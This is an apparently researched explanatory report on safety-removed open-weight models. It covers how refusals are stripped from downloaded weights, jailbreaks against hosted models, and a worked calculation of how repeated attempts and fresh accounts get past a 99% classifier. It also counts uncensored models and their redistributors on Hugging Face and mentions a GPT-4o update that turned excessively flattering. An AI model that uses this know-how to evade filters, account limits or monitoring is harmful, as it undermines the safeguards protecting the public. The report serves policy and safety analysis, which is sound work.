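# Open-weight AI models: can restricting downloads control the spread of versions with their safeguards removed?

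## What are open weights, and what does it mean to remove a model's safeguards?

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download and run. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all published models this way. Other models, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay on their provider's servers, and people use them through a website, an app or a programming interface. Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer can no longer change how that copy responds, as it could if the model were hosted, and the user may have edited the copy so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

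How much this matters depends on how capable the downloadable models are, and the best of them are close to the leading hosted models. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that the nonprofit SaferAI had evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found it only a few months behind leading hosted models on computer security and biology tasks.

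### What a download contains

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program for combining them. The program turns a question into numbers, combines these with the weights, and produces the answer piece by piece. Huo Jingnan's NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) compares the weights to knobs and dials in a machine. The larger of the two models that OpenAI released in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.8 billion weights. Training it took 2.1 million hours of computing on high-end chips, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and the result fits in a file of about 65 gigabytes. Although the file is enormously expensive to make, it can be copied for almost nothing.

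The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists seven levels of access to a model, from full secrecy to full openness. A developer may keep a model to itself, as Google did with Flamingo. It may offer the model only inside an application (Midjourney), let other people's software send it requests (Claude 4), or let customers train it further on their own examples without handing over the weights (GPT-5). Giving users the weights themselves, as with Llama 4 or DeepSeek R1, is a larger step. Some developers also release the training data and code, with or without restrictions on use.

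The step from hosting a model to releasing its weights is what matters for control. Customers who fine-tune a hosted model (train it further) can also damage its safeguards, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several papers that showed this. But the provider of a hosted model still holds the altered version and can withdraw it.

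Most downloadable models are not open source, although many people call them that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains definitions of the term, requires open-source AI to include the weights, the architecture, the code for running the model and "sufficiently detailed data information", though not necessarily the complete training data (*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, 2026). Most published models come without their training code or data, and Meta's Llama models also carry restrictive licences. Those licences are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work, which the terms explicitly forbade. Without the training data and code, a model is hard to reproduce from scratch, but the weights are enough to change how it behaves.

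### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

Developers protect a hosted model with two layers of safeguards, the inner one being in the weights. People rate the model's answers, including those to harmful requests, and training shifts the weights towards the answers they prefer, so the model learns to refuse harmful requests. Developers also collect wordings that have got past the refusals and train the model to refuse those too. Some filter dangerous material out of the training text so that the model never learns it.

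The outer layer runs on the provider's servers. It includes classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers and block those they flag as harmful. It also includes checks on account holders, usage logs, and the power to close accounts. If the model fails to refuse a harmful request, a classifier may still block it, and the provider has a record of the attempt.

A download does not include the outer layer, which was never part of the file. Z.ai can guard its own hosted version of GLM-5.2, but The Next Web points out that this protection is gone once somebody runs the weights on other hardware. A developer can publish a classifier to go with a model, and Mistral released a general-purpose one that summer. But whoever runs the model decides whether to switch the classifier on, and Casper and colleagues describe such external tools as trivial to disable. The developer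 also can't monitor use, since a model on a private computer needs no internet connection and sends its developer no record of what people ask it.

OpenAI called its document on gpt-oss a model card rather than a system card because other developers would build the systems around the models. It warned that some of these developers would have to add their own safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's hosted products.

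The inner layer does travel with the file, but anyone who has the file can edit it. That freedom is much of the reason for publishing weights, since it lets people adapt a model to a minority language or to medical notes. But Özcan and colleagues describe how well-meaning users can weaken the safeguards by accident when they train a model further, and how standard tests often miss the change. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that withstand editing, with mixed results so far.

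Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference between hosted and open-weight models with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluation found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released four months later. According to its model card, OpenAI could neither add mitigations nor revoke access after release. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

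### What removal changes

Removing a model's refusals is cheap and usually does little harm to its abilities. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers produced a version of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing and kept its scores on standard tests. But *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, notes that altered models can perform measurably worse and that the outcome is less certain for the largest ones.

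A jailbreak is a way of wording a request, for instance as a poem or role-play, that gets a harmful answer out of a model without changing its weights. It works on both hosted and downloaded models, but the user has to find a wording that succeeds. The provider of a hosted model may see the attempt, train against it or teach a classifier to catch it. With a safety-removed model, which is an open-weight model that somebody has altered so that it no longer refuses, the user can simply ask. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may also study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar hosted ones, which are more closely monitored and so harder to search directly.

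*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of what removing safeguards does. It tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests, on topics such as fraud, disinformation, illegal drugs and breaches of European and Chinese rules on AI. All but three of the requests were made without a jailbreak attempt. On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests and the modified ones with 80.0%. Another model, GPT-5, sorted the answers into six categories, and its labels matched Sokhansanj's on 99.3% of the 300 answers he also labelled by hand.

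A gap that wide is unlikely to be an accident of the sample, but the exact figures have limitations. Partial answers count as "compliance". Sokhansanj did not choose the 20 models at random from the thousands available, but favoured large, recent ones from each family that would still run on high-end consumer hardware. He also did not test each model against its own original, so the two averages do not compare the same models before and after modification.

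The baseline also varies by model and type of request. One of the five unmodified models complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. Some requests, such as one for a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty, are unsafe only under Chinese rules, and unmodified models answered certain kinds of these fairly often. Compliance with plainly harmful instructions rose more sharply after modification, from practically zero to more than 75%.

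The test measures a model's willingness to answer. A model that agrees to explain something dangerous may get it wrong, and as *Guardrails Under Test* puts it, "confident nonsense carries no uplift". Uplift is the help a model gives beyond what a person could find in public sources. The article treats a model's ability as the upper limit on the harm it can do, and its safeguards as deciding how much of that ability a user can reach.

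Compliance and dangerous abilities also change differently as models grow. Sokhansanj found no systematic link between size and compliance, and some models with 14 billion weights complied as readily as others with 70 billion. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) tested dangerous abilities in two model families before and after removal, and found that the difference widened with size. A small model and a large one may both comply with every request, but the large one can provide more dangerous help. An 80% compliance rate is therefore little guide to how dangerous a model is unless we also know what it can do.

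Some models have few safeguards to remove. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, as published, refused none of the offensive-security or sensitive biology tasks it received, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that the evaluators could not finish the security test.

### How a file reaches its users

Most large models would be too big for private computers without quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Weights commonly take 16 bits each, and at that precision gpt-oss-120b would fill about 234 gigabytes. OpenAI stored most of the model's weights at 4.25 bits, which reduces the file to 65 gigabytes and lets it fit on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller version runs on machines with 16 gigabytes. Models with about 8 billion weights, the most common size among the modified models in Sokhansanj's survey, take up some 16 gigabytes at 16 bits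 and already fit on a good consumer graphics card. At 4 bits they would need roughly 4 gigabytes. Quantisation can reduce accuracy, though usually not enough to matter in everyday use. It is a routine engineering step unrelated to safeguards, but it greatly increases the number of people who can run a given model, modified or not.

The files are mostly stored on hosting sites. The dominant one for language models is Hugging Face, which held more than two million models in September 2025. Developers publish their original models there, and other users publish altered versions. Hugging Face can remove a model or an account. A developer can also require people to log in or accept terms before they download, but this applies only to the developer's own page. According to Sokhansanj, third parties who upload a copy do not necessarily ask for the same credentials, so a user can get the model without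 meeting the developer's conditions. The site's public statistics count downloads, not people, so one person who sets up a model on three machines may be counted three times.

Many of those third parties are redistributors, accounts that repackage and republish models made by others. Much of their work is converting models that need specialist equipment into several quantised sizes for home computers. They do this for both ordinary and safety-removed models, and the account that publishes a modified model may not be the one that modified it. A single file may have passed through a developer, a modifier and a redistributor in three different countries. Casper and colleagues note that such long supply chains make it hard to say who is accountable when something goes wrong. However, a few accounts serve most downloads of safety-removed models, so a hosting site could start with those.

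### The claim in two parts

Sokhansanj concludes that central providers can keep patching jailbreaks by "restricting and filtering access or downloads of vulnerable models", but that the same methods will fail against safety-removed versions of open-weight models. The quoted phrase combines two methods, filtering access and restricting downloads. The provider of a hosted model filters access, because there is no download to restrict. A published model has no central point of access to filter, so control would have to come from restricting downloads, through a condition on the download page, removal by the hosting site, or a law against passing on the file. His claim is therefore that companies can repair hosted models by filtering access, but nobody can control published ones by restricting downloads.

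The first half assumes that the repairs hold, but a developer that can patch a model may not have done so. In 2026 the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, wordings that work across many kinds of request, in two leading hosted models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Hardly anyone disputes that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes this as a starting point, and so does Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in a July 2026 statement. The statement also opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls the harmless ones a public good. Anthropic sells hosted models and so has a commercial interest in the question, but *Guardrails Under Test* also says that released weights can't be recalled, while arguing that the future of AI probably depends on open weights.

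A restriction that cannot recall every copy may still reduce the number of people who get one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing a model from hosting sites puts a significant barrier in front of many casual misusers, but a motivated person can still find a copy that someone has stored or uploaded elsewhere. A restriction could therefore be worth having for its effect on casual misusers, even if it stopped no motivated ones.

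## Can a company fix a weakness in a model it keeps on its own servers?

A company can fix a known weakness in a hosted model for all its users at once, because every request goes through its servers. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its newest public model, Claude Fable 5, within hours of a government order prompted by a jailbreak. It trained a filter against that jailbreak and had the model back online in under three weeks. But the filter dealt with only one technique, and testers outside the company already knew of others, so Sokhansanj's account of providers steadily patching their models needs some qualification.

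### From report to repair

A repair starts when somebody finds a jailbreak and tells the provider. The finder may be an outside researcher, another company, a government, or the provider's own red team, which attacks the model to find its faults. Anthropic takes reports about Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service that passes security findings from independent researchers to companies. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels day and night.

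Staff then try the reported technique themselves to see whether it works and how much it unlocks. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for rating how serious a jailbreak is. A jailbreak scores higher if it takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have, works on many kinds of task, needs little effort to turn into a real attack, and could easily be found by other people. One that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 whatever its other features. In one hypothetical example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects it. A hosted model's jailbreak score therefore depends partly on what people can already do with the models they can download.

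The usual fix is to add or adjust a classifier. Anthropic writes down what it allows and forbids, generates artificial examples of both, and trains the classifier to tell them apart. Communications of the ACM describes this method as a departure from retraining the model itself, which is slower. To block a newly reported technique, the provider can train the classifier on examples of it. The provider can also make the classifier more cautious. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that it misses fewer harmful ones, and calls this extra blocking a safety margin. It gave Fable 5 a wider margin than any of its earlier models.

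Finally, the provider puts the new classifier in front of the model, and every later request passes through it. Users install nothing and cannot decline the change. If the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The provider can relax a filter in the same way. In August 2026, Anthropic cut Fable 5's blocks on biology requests by about 85% because too many had affected legitimate work, but it still blocked requests in areas such as virology and toxicology, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

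The developer of an open-weight model can confirm a jailbreak, train a version that resists it, and publish the result. But unlike a company that keeps its model on its own servers, it cannot replace the old version for everyone. The jailbreak will keep working on copies people have already downloaded, and on the quantised copies redistributors have posted, for as long as those copies exist. Every holder would have to download the new version and delete the old one. People install most security updates to protect themselves, but a jailbreak fix protects other people from the user, so anyone planning misuse has good reason to keep the old file.

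### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was released to everyone, so its safeguards had to block those abilities. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak.

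On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control directive issued on national-security grounds. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), records when access ended. He could still use Fable 5 at 9:01 that evening, and he set a script to send it a greeting about once a minute. At 9:59, less than five hours after the directive arrived, the greeting failed with an error message that recommended Opus 4.8.

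The government had acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic complied but objected. It said the bypass was narrow because it unlocked only one specific behaviour. It also said that the vulnerabilities it had reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that a narrow finding did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It added that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases, since no provider can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

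Later tests, which Anthropic ran itself, supported its factual claims. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the Amazon bypass would rank at or near the bottom of Anthropic's severity scale. Anthropic drafted that scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others after the suspension, and it has an obvious interest in a standard under which such a finding would not take a model offline.

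The government still has some reason to worry. Fable 5's safeguards restricted access to Mythos-level abilities, and a gap in them came to light within three days of release. That gap was harmless, but the next one may not be. This argument supports more testing, but it is a weaker case for a recall unless the gap already found leads to something dangerous.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and trained a classifier to target the behaviour it described. The company says the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that what still gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The new classifier interrupts more ordinary coding work than the old one.

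On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. The group consisted of more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on Anthropic's own services on July 1. Access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms was to follow.

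### What the repair left open

Those dates show that a provider can recall a hosted model in an evening and return it with a specific weakness largely closed. They are weaker evidence of how long a repair takes, because the timing of Fable 5's return did not depend on engineering alone. Willison quoted a report in which a person familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the return might depend mainly on an "attitude fix" by the company. Bove, citing Politico, reported that Amodei had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If the company and the administration had been on better terms, the same classifier might have gone live sooner, perhaps without any suspension.

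The recall also could not retrieve anything the model had already produced. Between June 9 and June 12, anyone who knew a working jailbreak could have saved the model's answers, and a list of vulnerabilities or attack code is as easy to copy as any other file. Anthropic said on June 12 that nobody had shown it a jailbreak leading to a harmful result, but that covers only what people chose to report. The company does keep Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, so it can search recent conversations for a jailbreak technique after learning of it.

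The fix covered only one technique. Before the suspension, the security firm 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, had tried its collection on Fable 5. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that eleven worked on the first day, which the firm treats as a minimum because it lost access before it could finish. The same article gives 130 working jailbreaks for Opus 4.7 and 91 for Opus 4.8. 0DIN's business gives it a reason to publicise jailbreaks, and these counts don't distinguish trivial bypasses from serious ones. Even so, the fall from 130 to 11 over three models is good evidence that hosted safeguards can improve quickly, though eleven is still more than the one Amazon reported.

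People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed shortly after Fable 5 launched to have broken it using only prompts, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. A provider that applies a strict definition will have fewer repairs to make and report.

Repairs may also fail. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item based on an article in IEEE Spectrum, reports the complaint of a researcher who worked with security specialists at Carnegie Mellon University. He says he found seven jailbreaks that worked on various language models, including two that worked on Claude. He reported those two to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved. Months later he tried one of them again with the same prompts, and it worked. He says the company did not answer his messages. This is one man's account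 at second hand, but the problem is familiar in software, where a fault marked as fixed can remain in the product or return in a later version. A new model can also be weaker than the one before. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found in automated tests that Fable 5.1 resisted attacks less well than Fable 5, though Franco used a different model to carry out the attacks.

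Anthropic expects people to keep finding jailbreaks, probably including universal ones, and aims to find the serious ones before criminals do. Whether a provider succeeds depends on how hard it looks. Far.ai found many universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though their providers could also fix their models.

### A hundred tries against a 99% filter

An attacker can get past a filter that stops 99% of attempts by trying repeatedly. If each try has a 1% chance of getting through, regardless of how the other tries turn out, the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. An attacker who tries 100 times therefore has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. That chance first exceeds 50% at 69 tries.

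The table gives the chance that at least one jailbreak attempt succeeds against each of three filters. The weakest filter roughly matches the classifiers Anthropic introduced in early 2025, which blocked about 95% of jailbreaks, according to VentureBeat.

| Attempts the filter stops | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 99.4% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
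| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Better filters help a good deal, and so does limiting the number of tries. If the provider closes an account after ten attempts, an attacker facing the 99% filter has about a 10% chance per account and needs ten accounts to make 100 tries. How much this slows the attacker depends on how hard it is to open another account. If a free email address is enough, it takes minutes. If the provider asks for a payment card or proof of identity, banned accounts are harder to replace.

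Monitoring can catch jailbreaks that get past the classifier. The classifier assesses one conversation at a time, as it happens, while staff or software reviewing stored records can find that an account has sent fifty variations of the same request. The provider can then close the account and use the successful variation to train the next classifier. Anthropic relies on both methods, and says it aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to produce and to quickly shut down any that succeed. It accepted that keeping customers' data for 30 days would lose it some goodwill. Many kinds of harm also require more than one answer from the model. A cyberattack may need dozens, so someone with a narrow jailbreak may have to find a new way past the classifier at each stage, which gives the provider more chances to notice.

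Real tries are not independent, however, so the true figure can be higher or lower. A classifier that has blocked a request will probably block it again if the user sends it unchanged. In the extreme case, where 1% of requests always get through and the rest never do, an attacker who repeats the same request 100 times has a 1% chance of success, the same as with a single try. Franco's tests partly fit this pattern, since successful attacks mostly came early and further tries added little. But attackers also learn from refusals and from one another. Once someone posts a wording that works, the next thousand people need only one try each, until the provider finds out and blocks it.

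For these reasons, the 63% is best treated as an example of how little one can conclude from a single success rate. The "over 99%" that Anthropic reported for its new classifier is even narrower, because it measures only how often the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report. A determined attacker blocked by that classifier would switch to another technique.

### Vetted users and delayed releases

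A provider can also reduce the number of attackers by choosing its users. Anthropic does this with Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access for defensive security work. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 because Anthropic checks customers before they can send requests.

Vetting users suits work in which the request alone doesn't reveal the purpose. Experts hired to find weak points in a company's network by breaking into it need much the same help as a criminal. The differences are who is asking and whether the network's owner has agreed, and a classifier reading the conversation can't verify either. Anthropic therefore blocks such requests on Fable 5, even from genuine defenders, until it can better limit access to people it can trust. When access was suspended in June, the directive distinguished between citizens and foreigners, but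 Anthropic could tell so little about its ordinary users that it had to cut off both. Vetted organisations were easier to deal with, and some of them got Mythos 5 back before the public got Fable 5 back.

Vetting also has limits. An outsider who steals an employee's password at an approved organisation gains that employee's access, and vetting is likely to weaken as the group grows. But the provider can still monitor how each organisation uses the model and withdraw access from one without affecting the rest.

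In an essay of November 30, 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

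Anthropic earns its money by selling access to models, so it gave up revenue by saying this, and its statement deserves more weight than its praise for its own safeguards. It means that a company with some of the most heavily tested filters in the industry does not consider them good enough for what it is now building. An open-weight developer can also delay a release, but a hosted provider can then open access in stages, first to vetted organisations and later to the public behind strict filters, and go back a stage if something goes wrong.

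### Stolen weights and copied answers

All of these controls depend on the weights staying on the provider's servers. If someone steals them, the thief gains the same freedom as the user of an open-weight model. Stealing Fable 5's weights would also give the thief the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted partners, because Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5. If the thief put the file online, the model would become open-weight without Anthropic's consent.

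The companies' defences against theft of their weights are open to doubt. In September 2026 CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI with the help of Claude. Copying a company's weights is harder than getting into its systems, because a careful company stores the weights separately and the files are so large that they take time to move. But if a small firm can get inside a leading AI developer, a government's hackers might be able to get further.

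Distillation is a way to copy a hosted model without breaking in to steal its weights. Someone sends the model a very large number of questions, records the answers, and trains another model to answer in the same way. The copy is usually imperfect, but it can acquire a useful part of the original's ability for much less than the original cost to develop. It lacks the provider's classifiers, and it may not refuse the requests the original refuses, because the copier can leave refusals out of the training examples.

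Repairing a hosted model gives some protection against people who train their own model on its answers, though not against theft of its weights. A copier can learn only from the answers the hosted model provides, so a filter that blocks detailed help with cyberattacks also keeps that help out of the copier's training data. Limits on accounts and requests slow the collection of answers, and monitoring may identify a customer whose questions cover a subject more systematically than ordinary use would. But many harmless answers on programming or chemistry can still teach a model general skills that have harmful uses. Closing the copier's account doesn't affect a model that has already been trained, and if the copier publishes that model's weights, the original provider has no more control over them than anyone else.

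## How many safety-removed models are there, and who makes and copies them?

By early March 2026, people had published on Hugging Face about 3,500 models with their safeguards deliberately removed, along with more than 8,000 compressed copies of them. About a thousand accounts made the uncompressed models, and most made only one. Three accounts made half of the compressed copies. These figures come from *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a survey that the AI security company 10a Labs published in September 2026. Other counts range from about 6,000 to nearly 12,000, mostly because definitions of a safety-removed model differ.

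### Searching by name, tag and account

Testing every model on Hugging Face is impractical. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* that installing one model takes ten minutes or more. At that rate, installing the 700,000 language models on the site in June 2024 one after another would take 13 years. Researchers therefore rely mainly on what uploaders write about their models.

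10a Labs searched for repositories, the pages on which Hugging Face stores model files, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used 43 search terms that strongly suggest removed safeguards and 12 that suggest it only in context, including Chinese and Japanese ones. It also went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. This produced 17,727 candidates, which GPT-5 then sorted into five groups:

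| Group | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original safety-removed models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |
| Merges, which blend such a model with others | 547 |
| Datasets that the classifier judged malicious | 178 |
| Unrelated search results | 5,367 |

Each original has about 2.4 copies on average, but the number varies widely between producers. Other accounts made some 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine per original. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9.

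### Producers and redistributors

10a Labs distinguishes producers, the accounts that remove safeguards, from redistributors, which compress and republish the modified models. It found at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 redistributors. Only 24% of the producers also redistribute.

About 61% of producers published only one model, while the 22 busiest accounts made 31% of the originals. The 31% figure may be a little high, because the survey covered every model from prolific accounts that were already known but included models from other accounts only if their wording indicated that safeguards had been removed.

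Redistributors take what they need from the producers' public pages, so the two groups can work together without being in contact. The largest redistributor has automated part of its work and takes requests through public discussions, roughly 3,000 so far. Users therefore partly determine what it copies, and the producer doesn't have to do anything.

The largest redistributor made 2,905 copies, or 36% of the total. Another account made 936 by searching for models described with words associated with removed safeguards, and safety-removed models make up 74% of its output. A third account, with 364 copies, converts models of every kind, and only 6% of its output is safety-removed. Its operator claims to belong to the largest redistributor's team, so the three accounts, which made about half of all the copies, may belong to only two operations.

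Redistributors of ordinary models have grown more popular too. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied the download history of 851,000 Hugging Face models and found a surge in intermediaries who compress, adapt and repackage other people's work. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, a community account that repackages models had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%, followed by DeepSeek at 9.6%. Redistributors of safety-removed models mostly provide a service that people already expect for ordinary ones.

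Businesses also take part. 10a Labs reports that a company selling access to AI models commissioned a safety-removed model from a well-known producer. Community redistributors, including the two largest, then made 73 copies of it, just as they would with a hobbyist's model.

Downloads are even more concentrated than copies. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* covers 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads up to September 9, 2025. The top five accounts had 60.6% of those downloads. The top 20 had 85.8%, though they held only 54% of the repositories. The abstract gives the 60.6% figure for the "top 5%" of accounts, which would be 65 accounts. The body makes clear that five accounts is correct, but 10a Labs repeats the error.

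### The jump in late 2025

Until November 2025, removing a model's safeguards usually took some understanding of how the model works inside. A free tool then reduced the job to a single command. According to 10a Labs, the tool was used to make none of the new originals in October and 132 of them, or 55.5%, in November. Producers had published about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months, and published about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

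The tool also brought in new people, and the number of producers rose from roughly 640 to 1,055. The tool's users were more likely to publish repeatedly; about 49% published only one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning.

The tool probably doesn't explain the whole increase, though. In the first quarter of 2026 it accounted for 54% of new originals. If the total was 338 a month, that leaves about 155 a month from elsewhere, well above the earlier 89. The tool may have made some of those too, since 21% of all originals carry no sign of the method used and another 17% indicate a general method without naming a tool. The average of 89 also covers nearly two years, so output just before the release may already have been higher. And a search misses models that are no longer online, which could make output in the early months look lower than it was. Even so, there is little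 doubt that the tool is important, because it went from nothing to more than half of output in a month.

The number of modified models turned out to depend a great deal on the labour of making them. Sokhansanj, whose data stop two months before the tool's release, noted an apparent slowdown and suggested that developers were publishing fewer notable base models to modify. This was a reasonable reading of the figures available in autumn 2025, but it assumed that the supply of base models was the constraint.

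### Which models people modify

Of the repositories that 10a Labs identified, 57% derive from Western base models and 38% from Chinese ones. Another 1% derive from models made in other countries, such as the United Arab Emirates and South Korea, and 10a Labs could not trace the rest. Meta's Llama accounts for 52% of the Western group, followed by Google's Gemma with 17% and Mistral's models with 15%. Alibaba's Qwen accounts for 80% of the Chinese group.

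The Chinese share of new repositories rose from 1% in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since ranged between 43% and 51%. Sokhansanj saw the same shift in his collection, where Qwen's share rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards.

People seem to modify whichever models are popular. 10a Labs thinks availability explains the use of Chinese models better than weaker safeguards do, and the habits of individual producers support this. One leading producer takes 61% of its base models from Chinese families, but two others take 83% and 69% of theirs from Western ones. The shift toward Chinese models also follows the wider market. Longpre and colleagues found that Chinese developers had 6.3% of all downloads since 2020, compared with 27.5% for American developers. Among models created in the year to August 2025, however, Chinese developers had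 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%.

The difficulty of removing safeguards may still play some part. Microsoft's Phi models fell from 3.5% to 1.4% of Sokhansanj's collection even though Microsoft kept releasing new versions. He suggests that their specialised training may make the safeguards harder to remove, but he did not test this, and Phi may simply have been less popular.

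Models with 3 to 8 billion weights, small enough to run on home computers, make up 41% of the repositories in the 10a Labs survey. They are far smaller than the most capable open-weight models, so the number of repositories is a poor measure of how much dangerous ability is in circulation.

### What people build with them

A model on a hosting site may never be used, so 10a Labs also searched GitHub, where programmers publish their code, for applications that run on safety-removed models. It narrowed 44,705 candidates to 1,643 applications that include, recommend or default to such a model. General chatbots make up 37% of these, while security tools and document-processing programs make up 16% each. Most have a small following, and together they have about 11,600 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark), an average of about seven each.

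The survey classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the rest as ambiguous. It apparently had no category for harmless programs, so the other 75% includes document tools as well as software that might serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

Lin and colleagues found a much lower malicious share, about 6%. Two security professionals spent seven days reading 1,045 GitHub projects and found 229 that used uncensored models. They judged 14 of these malicious, all of them for sexual role-play or storytelling, and described most of the others as having benign purposes. Their data are older, and malicious tools may have become more common since. But the gap between 6% and 25% could also come entirely from how each team defined "malicious". Neither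 figure shows whether anyone used an application to commit a crime.

About 43% of the applications mention a particular model registry in their instructions, and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. The registry lets a user fetch and start a model with one command. One family of safety-removed models powers 30% of the applications, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to the family's presence in that registry and secondarily to the number of models its creator has published.

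Programmers created about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, as the registry was maturing and several months before the new removal tool multiplied the supply of models. 10a Labs concludes that use follows ease of installation more closely than the number of models available.

This convincingly explains which models people choose. A programmer who wants a chatbot that never refuses needs only one model that works, so a ten-thousandth repository adds little to the choice. It less convincingly explains why the number of applications grew. AI coding assistants were also improving in 2025, which made every kind of application easier to write. The registry is also a common way to run ordinary models at home, so its name would appear often anyway.

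Compressed copies probably account for more than the 10.1% of downloads that Sokhansanj reported. Repositories with compressed models made up 47.5% of his sample, and he inferred from their low share of downloads that people prefer full-size files, partly because these are easier to modify further. However, he treated every repository without a clear label as full-size. The largest redistributor, whose business is compression, had 9.2 million downloads in his data, yet he recorded only 2.76 million for the most common compressed format. He left about a third of the repositories out of the compression analysis, which may explain part of the discrepancy. His figure also wouldn't include downloads through a separate registry.

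### Why the totals differ

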